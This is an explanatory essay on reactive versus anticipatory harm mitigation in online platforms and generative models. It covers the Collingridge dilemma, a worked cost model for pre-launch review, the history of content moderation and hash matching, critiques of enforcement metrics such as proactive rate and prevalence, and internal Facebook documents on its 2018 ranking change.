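# Reactive and anticipatory harm mitigation in the deployment of generative models

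## Repairing harm after launch and preventing it before

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for the teams and practices by which an online service limits abuse of its product and harm to its users. The work includes dealing with fraud, spam, harassment, hate speech and images of child sexual abuse, and some companies call it integrity. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, the term emerged between 1999 and 2010. The auction site eBay, an early user of the term, used "trust" to mean trust among its users and in the company, and "safety" to mean keeping those users safe. Teams now vary widely in size, and the UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* found one of 10 people and one of 40,000.

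Trust and safety has no single agreed definition. The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023), a report from an American think tank, gives several, one of which describes it as the study of how people abuse the internet, "often using products the way they are designed to work." This definition includes harm that involves no hacking or malfunction, such as when a stranger sends threats through a messaging feature that is working as designed.

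A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or other output in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative models. Unlike a social media platform, which mostly carries what its users have made, a generative model makes the material itself.

The companies behind both kinds of product can use reactive mitigation, which means finding and repairing a harm after it has occurred in use, as a town does when it puts up a stop sign after a crash at a crossroads. They can also use anticipatory mitigation, which means finding a likely harm and reducing it before the product or feature reaches users, as a carmaker does when it fits seatbelts in the factory. TSPA's *Safety by Design* also uses the seatbelt example to explain safety by design, the practice of building protections into a product from its first design instead of adding them later.

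Few companies rely only on repair or only on prevention. According to TSPA's *Industry Overview*, early trust and safety teams answered legal requests, removed posts that users had flagged and added barriers to abuse they had already discovered, while today's teams often advise on a product during its early design. The older work continues. Even advocates of safety by design do not promise to prevent every harm, and their aims include a remedy for harmed users.

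### Two meanings of "proactive"

Platform companies often describe their work as proactive, which obscures the difference between acting before launch and acting after it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes a "proactive rate", which its page *Proactive rate* defines as the percentage of all the content or accounts acted on that the company found and dealt with before users reported them. The figure measures real progress. According to Facebook (2021), the vast majority of its removals in 2016 started from user reports. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* points out that many people have already seen a post by the time someone flags it. Software that finds the post sooner spares some of them from seeing it.

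Suppose a video site adds a comment feature on Monday. On Tuesday a user posts a threat, and a program deletes it within a second. Meta would call the deletion proactive because nobody had reported the threat, but it is not anticipatory mitigation because the feature had already launched and the threat had already been posted. Anticipatory work would have happened the week before launch, when the designers could have decided not to let strangers comment on a child's videos.

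People who teach the subject disagree about whether automatic detection is reactive or proactive. The lecture slides by François, Olaizola Rosenblat and Soeth, in *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, list it as "reactive", alongside the handling of user reports, and reserve "proactive" for safety by design and building healthy communities. TSPA's *SbD* lists media hashing, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with a list of known abuse images, as "proactive", alongside risk assessment of new features. The Atlantic Council, which describes a modern team as "not just traffic cops, but seatbelt makers", makes the same division as François and colleagues.

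Media hashing is the hardest case to classify as reactive or anticipatory. It can prevent harm by blocking a picture before any user sees it, but only if someone has already found that picture and added it to the list, and it runs on a service that is already open. Deciding before launch to install such a filter is anticipatory, but each time the filter blocks a picture, it is reacting to an earlier discovery, however quickly it works.

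Keeping the two senses apart also makes it harder to misread the proactive rate, which counts only content that the company acted on. If users post 1,000 threats and the company removes 100, 95 of which its software found before any report, the proactive rate is 95% even though 900 threats are still up. The rate also doesn't show whether a different design would have led to fewer threats.

### Where a company can act

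A platform can step in at several moments between the design of a feature and the punishment of a user. DRCF's *ASPARC framework*, a set of diagrams from a joint forum of British regulators, follows a post from the author's registration to the platform's response and shows most of these moments in detail. In rough order of time they are:

- Design: before a feature opens, the company decides what it will allow, for instance who can message whom and whether an account starts out private.
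- Upload: as a user posts, the platform can show a reminder of its rules, compare the file with known abuse images, or run the text through a classifier, a program that estimates whether the content breaks a rule.
- Ranking: the platform can leave a post up but show it to fewer people, or put a warning label on it.
- User report: someone flags a post and a moderator or a program assesses it. The post usually stays visible in the meantime.
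- Account: the platform can check a user's age at registration, and later restrict, suspend or ban the user.

Some products do not allow intervention at every stage. A livestream reaches viewers as it is recorded, so the platform cannot check it before they see it. Livestreaming services therefore rely on user reports and on design, according to the DRCF.

The developer of a generative model has a different set:

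- Training data: the developer can remove dangerous or illegal material from the text and images from which the model will learn.
- Training: the developer can teach the model, through examples and feedback on its answers, to refuse some requests and to handle others with care.
- Input check: a filter reads the user's request before the model answers.
- Output check: a filter reads the answer before the user receives it.
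- Account: the developer can warn, limit or suspend a user who keeps trying to misuse the model.
- Rollback: the developer withdraws a released version and restores an earlier one.

An output check resembles a platform's upload check, except that the developer's own product generated the text. A developer can tighten a filter in hours, but a change to the training data has no effect until the developer trains a model again. Filters, account rules and rollback work only when the model runs on computers the developer controls. The effects of changes to the training data or the training itself stay in the model wherever it runs, though a later user with the right access may be able to train them away.

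### The Collingridge dilemma

A company that could foresee every harm would do all its repairs at the design stage, where they cost least. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this seldom happens. People can easily change a young technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify a change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

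Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how cars were designed or used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the damage is easy to measure, but the car is very hard to change because other technologies have developed around it and would have to change too. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason, which is that by the time regulators understand a harm, many people and firms have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

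Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible when a mistake can be discovered quickly and at little expense, does little damage, and takes little time and money to fix. Software seems to fit this description, because an online service can change a feature for all its users overnight, which no carmaker can do with cars already on the road. This is a serious argument for launching first and repairing afterwards. Some AI developers have made a version of it to support iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models early and often so that real use reveals their risks.

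Croy identifies a weakness in the advice to stay ready to correct mistakes. Staying ready costs money, because someone has to watch for errors, bear their cost when they happen, and wait for the repair. Early in a technology's life, nobody can estimate those costs, for the same reason that nobody can foresee the harms. In 1908, for example, an official could not have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy also objects that the mistakes may turn out to be trivial, making the readiness a waste, and that a race against time, such as the search for an AIDS cure, can justify a less flexible path.

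Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that some is needed even to choose what to keep correctable. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than they could forecast those of the car in 1908. Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge's own work, that experience with similar decisions can be enough to avoid the big mistakes even when people know little about the particular technology. This seems right for most online products. A team that adds private messages to a game cannot know how many users will send threats, but it can be sure that some will, because users of earlier messaging services did.

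The dilemma is therefore harder for some technologies than for others, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes the easier cases from the harder ones. Societies have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant. They have also done well with civil aviation, where a limited number of skilled organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of protection. They have done worse where the mechanism of harm was unknown until researchers discovered it, as when chemists learned that refrigerants destroy ozone, and where the harm depends on how people adapt to a device, as with smartphones. The article also counts artificial intelligence among the hard cases, because the term covers a loose collection of abilities that carry very different risks.

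Some researchers would try to reduce this ignorance by predicting a technology's effects before it is released. In *Predicting the traffic jam not the automobile*, Ball reports that a team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin asked readers to imagine that behavioural scientists had predicted the effects of social media on mental health and democracy before social media existed. Ball suggests that people might then have designed and regulated it differently. Collingridge, however, doubted that anyone could make such predictions.

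### When a delay pays for itself

A company with a finished product can launch it immediately or review its risks first. TSPA lists a formal risk review before launch as one feature of the most mature safety programmes, but a review also delays the product's benefits.

Without a review, the company and its users suffer a loss L:

L = h × t + I

Here h is the harm per day, t is the number of days until the company has detected and repaired the fault, and I is the harm that no repair can undo. A review delays the launch by d days and gives up a benefit of B on each of them, so it costs B × d. It prevents a share r of the loss. The review pays when

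r × L > B × d

In a hypothetical case, a fault does $20,000 of harm a day and takes 10 days to detect and repair, for a loss of $200,000, and the company can put everything right afterwards. If the product brings a benefit of $10,000 a day, a 14-day review before launch costs $140,000 in lost benefit. The review must then prevent 70% of the harm to break even, which few reviews can do. If the same fault also does $2 million of permanent damage, the loss rises to $2.2 million, and the review breaks even if it prevents about 6% of the harm.

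| Invented case | h | t | I | Loss without review | Cost of review | Share the review must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm, repair in 10 days | 20 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Reversible harm, repair in 2 days | 20 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 140 | more than 100% |
| Reversible harm, repair in 100 days | 20 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 140 | 7% |
| Permanent harm, repair in 10 days | 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 140 | about 6% |
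| Permanent harm, repair in 2 days | 20 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,040 | 140 | about 7% |

Quick repair is a good substitute for review as long as the harm is reversible. When repair takes only two days, even a perfect review costs more than the loss it would prevent. But quick repair does almost nothing about permanent damage. The case for review is nearly as strong for a harm that goes unnoticed for 100 days as for a permanent one, even though the company could in principle undo all of it. Collingridge's test for a correctable decision covers both terms, since t is small when people discover a mistake quickly and I is zero when they can fully correct it.

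The calculation requires knowing h, t and I before the launch, and Croy's objection applies to all three. Uncertainty also distorts what managers learn from experience. Suppose the permanent damage occurs in only one launch in fifty but then amounts to 100,000. The average is still 2,000 per launch, so the review is still worth doing at about 6%. Yet forty-nine launches in fifty would have gone well without it, and a manager looking back on them sees fourteen lost days each time and no disaster. Using an average also equates a small chance of ruin with frequent minor losses, an equivalence that few people exposed to the ruin would accept.

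The formula adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and private, while the harms tend to be delayed and collective. If the company in the example collects the whole benefit of an early launch but bears only a tenth of the harm, it counts a loss of 220 instead of 2,200, and the review must prevent 64% of the harm instead of 6% to be worthwhile to the company. This bias is made worse because revenue lost to a delay is easier to measure than the performance of a trust and safety team. The Atlantic Council reports that many companies see trust and safety as a cost, and that a chief executive has almost no way to tell whether the team is doing well. Delay can also hurt people outside the company whom the product would have helped.

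People's use of a product also reveals things that a review cannot, and the formula omits this benefit. When harm depends on how people adapt to a product, some of the evidence appears only after they have it. Lessons from ten days of harm may then make the next five products safer, though the people harmed in those ten days did not agree to be harmed for that purpose. A trial with a few hundred volunteers can provide some of the same knowledge at a much smaller h, if the harm is common enough to show up in a group that size.

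## From user complaints to automatic detection on platforms, 1996 to 2021

### Laws that let a host wait

In the 1990s, the owner of a website or chat room usually moderated it, deleting nasty comments and blocking spammers by hand. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, almost no technology company had a dedicated team for this before the early 2000s. Companies looked for abuse that annoyed everyone at once, such as spammers opening accounts in bulk, but dealt with most other problems only after somebody complained.

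American courts had given online services a reason not to review what their users posted. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a libel in a forum whose contents it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court decided the opposite about a competitor, Prodigy, which screened its bulletin boards for offensive language. The court reasoned that Prodigy had become a publisher by choosing what to delete, and publishers are liable for libel.

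Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, whether or not the service moderates, and a service that removes objectionable material in good faith is not liable for doing so.

Section 230 did not oblige a service to respond to complaints. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats, complained to AOL repeatedly and later sued over its slow response. He lost in 1997, when a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after he had complained. The protection has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright, and lawyers dispute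 whether it covers text produced by a generative model.

For copyright, Congress set up a procedure known as notice and takedown in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998:

1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy, and states in good faith that the use is unauthorised.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
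3. The user can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

The act protects a host that follows the procedure from damages, and explicitly does not require it to monitor its service to qualify. But a host takes a legal risk by ignoring a notice and almost none by obeying it, so it has little reason to question a bad notice.

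The European Union applied a similar principle to all illegal content. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, as TSPA describes it, a hosting service was exempt from liability if it removed illegal material as fast as possible after learning of it. The directive also barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. A company that searched its own servers could therefore acquire duties that a competitor avoided by not searching. American law on images of child sexual abuse has a similar gap. A company that learns of such an image must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse, but it does not have to search for such images.

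### From a flag to a decision

YouTube publishes its current procedure for user reports, which shows how a complaint becomes a decision:

1. A logged-in viewer clicks "Report" under a video and picks a reason, such as hateful content.
2. The flag joins a queue for human review. Flags from "Priority Flaggers", charities and government agencies that YouTube has trained in its rules, go ahead of the rest.
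3. A reviewer checks the video against all the rules, not only the one the viewer picked.
4. The reviewer leaves the video up, restricts it (to adults, for example) or removes it, and YouTube emails the uploader.
5. The uploader can appeal, and a second review upholds or reverses the decision.

The video stays up until step 4, so the delay t in the previous section's loss formula is the wait for someone to complain plus the wait in the queue. The wait in the queue can be long. Singapore's media regulator found in its 2024 assessment that most social media services took five days or more on average to respond to reports of harmful content, according to Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication. The companies had publicly promised to respond much faster.

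Much of the work of reviewing flags is also wasted. People sent YouTube more than 30 million flags between October and December 2017. In YouTube's first enforcement report, which covered the same months, people had flagged about 1.6 million of the removed videos before any software did, according to the original counts in YouTube's log of corrections. Several people may flag the same video, and some flag videos they merely dislike.

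Some abuse is never reported. People who trade images of child abuse in a private group do not report each other, so a service that relies on complaints will never find out about them.

### Twelve people and one rule

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but it doesn't make their decisions consistent. Dave Willner, a member of Facebook's original team of moderators, helped write its first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a March 2024 talk at Harvard, published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, Willner argued that the public debate about moderation focuses too much on companies' values and too little on their inability to sort content accurately. Around 2009, for example, Facebook faced a controversy over photographs of breastfeeding. To Willner, the hard part was getting a large number of moderators to consistently distinguish those photographs from other nudity.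 He didn't find the question of whether mothers should be able to post them very interesting.

Willner's reasons are mostly practical. A usable set of rules can be at most five or six pages long, because few people can apply a hundred-page document while making a thousand decisions a day, or about one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Moderators read the rules, use them a few times and then work from a rough memory of them, so rule changes take time to affect their decisions. The work is also dull and distressing, and moderators leave quickly. At the home-rental company Airbnb, where Willner also worked, members of the outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average.

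In the best-known part of the talk, Willner describes a test at Facebook of twelve full-time employees who had spent a year reporting child abuse material to NCMEC. His team asked them to sort material into "report" and "do not report" without talking to each other, and they agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner had expected this to be the easiest category to agree on, and says that most others were worse. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules included a general ban on anything "sexually explicit", and the moderators began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

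Willner gave the 40% figure from memory and did not explain how the team had calculated it. It cannot be the rate at which pairs of employees agreed. Even if 12 people split six against six on a yes-or-no question, 30 of the 66 possible pairs still agree, which is 45%. The figure more likely counts the items on which all 12 gave the same answer. If each of them independently gives the majority answer with probability p, then all 12 agree with a probability of about p¹², and

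p¹² = 0.4 gives p ≈ 0.93

Each employee may therefore have agreed with the majority 93% of the time. That is much better than 40% suggests, but a moderator with that record who makes a thousand decisions a day would still disagree with the majority on 70 of them. The real disagreements were probably concentrated on difficult images, such as those in which a person's age is unclear, so the employees were probably more consistent on the easy ones.

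The automatic classifiers of that period were trained on moderators' past decisions, and Willner describes them as predicting what a moderator would have done, inconsistencies included. Whenever the company changed a rule, the classifiers needed thousands or tens of thousands of new examples. Moderators could produce these only after learning the new rule themselves, so the software was often out of date.

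### Hash matching

Hash matching avoids much of this difficulty, because people classify a picture once and software only has to recognise it afterwards. The best-known system for child abuse images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009 and Facebook adopted in 2011. It works roughly as follows:

1. A trained person confirms that a picture shows child sexual abuse.
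2. Software converts the picture to black and white and to a standard size, so that changes of colour or resolution make little difference.
3. The software divides the picture into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square.
4. These measurements form the hash, a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint. Organisations can share the hash without sharing the picture.
5. When a user uploads a picture, the platform calculates its hash in the same way and compares it with every hash on the list. If the difference between two hashes is below a set threshold, the platform treats them as a match, blocks the upload and reports it.

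PhotoDNA needs a threshold because abusers crop, compress and relabel their files. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. With a looser threshold, PhotoDNA catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures.

The method cannot detect a photograph that an abuser took this morning, whatever the threshold, because the photograph is not yet on any list. It also spreads mistakes made in step 1. If a team like Willner's 12 colleagues, who were classifying material for the PhotoDNA databases, wrongly lists a picture, every platform that uses the list will block every copy.

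In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar shared database for terrorist images and videos. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs it. When a member removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members can then look for matches and decide what to do with them under their own rules. They need this freedom because context matters more here than with child abuse material. A beheading video that a terrorist group posts as propaganda may also appear lawfully in a news report.

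### Russian interference, Myanmar and Christchurch

Between 2016 and 2019, three events caused harm that neither complaints nor lists of known files had prevented.

The first was Russian interference in the 2016 American presidential election. In September 2017 Facebook announced that it had discovered hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising bought by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. *Fighting the Forever War*, by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, describes the discovery from inside the company. When a director asked Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, whether the company had found everything, he said no. Facebook later told Congress that the agency's posts might have reached 126 million people.

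The Russian staff pretended to be Americans and used Facebook's accounts, groups and advertisements in the ordinary way, without hacking the site. Their readers had no reason to report what looked like the opinions of other Americans, and the posts would not have been on any list of known files. Stamos blames a habit of building products on the assumption that people are good and will use them as intended. From 2018 Facebook required political advertisers in the United States to prove their identity and location, and put their advertisements in a public archive. It also began to remove whole networks of fake accounts because of how they behaved together, whatever they posted.

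Facebook failed to moderate hate speech in Myanmar because it was poorly equipped to handle Burmese. It had become the country's main way of using the internet, and soldiers and nationalists used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled the country after the army attacked them in August 2017. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. Much of the country also typed in a local font encoding that Facebook's tools handled badly. Stamos and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which platforms spend most of their effort on the languages their executives speak and on countries where the press and politicians can hurt them.

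In 2018 Facebook admitted that it had not done enough in Myanmar. It hired about 100 reviewers who spoke Burmese, banned the army's commander-in-chief and built software to detect hate speech in Burmese. In the last quarter of 2017, by its own figures, Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, that share had risen to 63%. Most of this work came after the killings and expulsions.

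On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched during the broadcast and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and people had viewed the video about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it. Facebook's classifiers also missed it, because the company had few similar videos to train them on.

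Facebook used hash matching to remove copies of the Christchurch attack video. It removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 got onto the site first, partly because people kept editing the video to defeat the matching. Facebook added more than 800 visibly different versions to GIFCT's database. In May 2019 Facebook began to suspend people from live broadcasting after a single serious offence. GIFCT adopted a protocol for sharing hashes quickly during an attack, and governments and companies signed the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist content. Of these measures, only the restriction on live video could have stopped a first broadcast, and only if Facebook had already caught the broadcaster breaking its rules.

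### What the published figures count

Under pressure to show that they were improving, the companies began to publish figures on their own enforcement. The first transparency reports had been about governments. Google started in 2010 with a report on government requests for data about its users, and other technology companies followed. YouTube issued its first report on enforcing its own rules in April 2018, and Facebook issued one a month later. Facebook's reports came to include these measures:

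- Content actioned: how many posts the company removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on.
- Proactive rate: the share of it found before any user report.
- Prevalence: the estimated share of all content views that were views of rule-breaking content. The company takes a sample of views, reviewers label what people saw, and the company calculates the share that broke the rules.
- Appealed and restored content: how many decisions users challenged, and how many posts the company put back. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes posts that it restored after noticing a mistake itself.

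As the previous section's example of 1,000 threats showed, a company can have a high proactive rate while most violations stay up. The rate can even move in the wrong direction. In the table below, the company starts with a proactive rate of 4,850 ÷ 5,000, or 97%.

| Invented case | Violating posts | Removed | Removed before any report | Proactive rate | Violations still up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
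| Starting point | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,850 | 97% | 95% |
| Company finds more and answers more reports | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Company ignores every report | 100,000 | 4,850 | 4,850 | 100% | 95.15% |

The company in the second row has doubled its removals and its proactive rate has fallen. In the third row it has stopped listening to its users and has a perfect score. To work out the last column an outsider would need the total number of violating posts, which enforcement reports do not give. (Facebook's internal estimates for hate speech became public through a whistleblower in 2021.)

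Companies themselves blur this difference. In 2021, YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* stated that automated flagging could detect 94% of all rule-breaking content on the site. The 94% very probably came from the enforcement report, which gives the share of *removed* videos that software flagged first.

Prevalence is a better measure of harm because it includes content that the company missed. YouTube's version, the violative view rate, is the percentage of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube began to track it in 2017 and published it in 2021. YouTube counts views because, it argues, a video removed after a few hours with thousands of views may do more harm than one that stays up for over a day and gets a hundred.

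Rule-breaking views are rare, so a small random sample would catch too few of them to give a steady estimate. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains how YouTube deals with this. A classifier gives each video a score for its risk of breaking the rules, and YouTube divides all views into five groups, four by score and one for videos that have no score yet. It samples thousands of views a day, taking disproportionately many from the riskier groups, and human reviewers judge each sampled video. The estimate is then

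rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + W₄p₄ + W₅p₅

where W is a group's share of all views and p is the share of its sampled views that broke the rules. The weights stop the extra sampling of risky videos from inflating the result. Each day YouTube adjusts the sample sizes using the rates in each group over the previous 90 days.

Barnett tested the method on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. With 4,000 sampled views a day, the daily estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Over a 91-day quarter, the daily errors largely cancel out, leaving a margin of error of about 0.01 points, in line with what YouTube publishes.

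Google paid for Barnett's review, which found the sampling "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Barnett did not assess the classifier or the quality of the human reviewers, and had no access to the underlying data. YouTube's margins of error also leave out reviewers' mistakes, which can greatly distort the measured rate when violations are so rare. If 0.1% of views are of videos that break the rules and reviewers wrongly flag one acceptable video in a thousand, the measured rate is about 0.2%, double the true rate. The NZ Herald objected in 2021 that the measure depends on YouTube's own rulings and that no independent auditor had checked it. If YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations, the rate can fall without any change in what people watch.

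### The same measures up to 2026

According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, the violative view rate fell from between 0.63% and 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to between 0.16% and 0.18% three years later. By the last quarter of 2024 it was 0.08% to 0.09%. The total fall of nearly nine-tenths is too large for sampling error to explain, and YouTube credits much of the early decline to machine learning. Some of the decline may come from a change in measurement, since the 2017 and 2018 figures cover only the last 28 days of each quarter. Changes to the rules also affect the rate. It rose slightly in early 2025 because YouTube tightened its online gambling policy and more videos counted as violations. The measure has never covered spam, and it includes livestreams only if they remain on the site as ordinary videos.

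YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. Removal figures are most informative when they show how many people had already watched. Figures that Google had online in March 2025 show that, in one quarter, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos, and software was the first to flag 96.5% of them. About 55% of the removed videos had no views. Another 1.27%, or about 120,000 videos, had more than 10,000 views each, for a total of at least 1.2 billion views.

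TikTok's figures are similar. It removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos published between April and June 2026, 99.5% of them before any user report, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It also reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals. Yet Singapore's regulator found 17 cases of terrorist content from Singapore-based TikTok accounts in 2025, and 73 cases of child sexual exploitation material aimed at Singapore users on X, formerly Twitter. Marketing-Interactive reported that both companies removed the material only after the regulator pointed it out. Ninety cases would make no visible difference to a proactive rate based on 188 million removals.

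In January 2025 Meta stopped searching automatically for breaches of its less serious rules and went back to relying on user reports for them, saying that the software made too many mistakes. It kept searching automatically for material such as child exploitation and terrorism. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by half, and prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the increases in violent content and harassment were small and that the number of posts removed for hate fell steeply.

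Outside groups have reported much larger changes. A report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, 2026). Violent threats against American lawmakers also rose sharply after the change, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Meta has rejected a similar claim about antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*). Meta's figures and the campaigners' could both be correct, because prevalence is an average over billions of views and can hold steady while a few hundred politicians receive far more abuse. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people, and posts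 that the rules allow do not count towards prevalence.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover the first half of 2026. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes this to large language models, which it now uses to find violations. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events.

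Such small movements are hard to interpret because Meta keeps changing how it measures. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. It also said that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report on. Part of the later fall on Facebook may therefore come from a change in the people or tools that label the samples.

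Since late 2025, Meta has also published its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. In the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true. If people publish a million posts and Meta removes 1,000 of them with 91% precision, it makes 90 mistakes, which is 9% of its removals and 0.009% of the posts.

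In Europe, outsiders can also look at individual decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must send a copy to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each of its billions of entries gives the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, the dates of the post and the decision, and whether software found the post or made the decision. Researchers can use the entries to compare how quickly platforms act, but they cannot check whether a decision was right because the database does not include the post itself. Posts that a platform did not restrict have no entry.

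### Launch decisions in the figures

None of these measures covers decisions about whether to launch a feature. A company that delays a feature for a month, or drops it because a risk review found problems, has no content to count. If designers stop strangers from commenting on children's videos, the abusive comments are never posted, and the company may report fewer removals than the year before. Someone who saw only the enforcement figures could mistake the drop for neglect.

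The closest these documents come to describing a pre-launch check is a test of draft rules. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company gives a draft rule to its most experienced moderators to see whether they can apply it accurately. If they can, hundreds of others try it before it takes effect. This is a sensible response to the disagreements that Willner described, but it does not test whether a new feature will attract abuse.

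A harmful launch can improve a platform's prevalence figure, which is the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Suppose that a platform has 100 million views a month, of which 100,000 are of rule-breaking posts, so prevalence is 0.10%. It opens live video to everyone, and the feature is popular. Three months later the platform has 250 million views a month, of which 200,000 are of rule-breaking posts. People now see twice as much prohibited material, but prevalence has fallen to 0.08%.

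## What whistleblowers and court records show companies knew, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, former employees and courts have made public thousands of pages of internal documents, nearly all of them from Facebook and its parent company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Unlike enforcement figures, these documents can show which safety measures a company considered and rejected. They also help outsiders examine whether the company failed to foresee a harm or foresaw it and went ahead. Many cases fit neither description, because staff discovered the harm after launch, measured it and designed a repair, which managers then refused, weakened or postponed.

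The largest collection of internal documents came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021 and gave copies of its research, presentations and staff discussions to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the press. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* reports that Facebook called the documents a "curated selection" that did not fairly represent its work. Haugen did choose what to copy, so the collection cannot show how often Facebook accepted its researchers' advice. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, told CBS News that the documents matched what he had seen in more than a decade at the company, but he was not a neutral source because he had quit over Facebook's effect on society.

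### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The company said the change would bring friends and families closer. It also hoped to reverse a fall in comments and other activity, according to The Wall Street Journal's account of the documents.

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. A like earned 1, an emoji reaction or a share without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. It then favoured posts that it expected to earn many points. In simplified form,

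score = sum of (points for an interaction × probability of that interaction)

The formula gives 1 point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment, whether the comment is kind or insulting. Suppose 20% of viewers would like a holiday photograph and 0.5% would write a substantial comment. The photograph scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.35. If 4% would like an angry political post and 3% would write a substantial comment, the post scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 0.94. The political post ranks far higher, although a fifth as many people would like it.

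In 2017, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The Washington Post found a message in which an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Two employees therefore foresaw that harm was possible, but their messages don't show that the company knew how large it would be and accepted it.

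Stronger evidence came in 2019, when Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Political parties in Europe also told Facebook staff that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacks. One party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The complaint fits the arithmetic above, though politicians have their own reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone.

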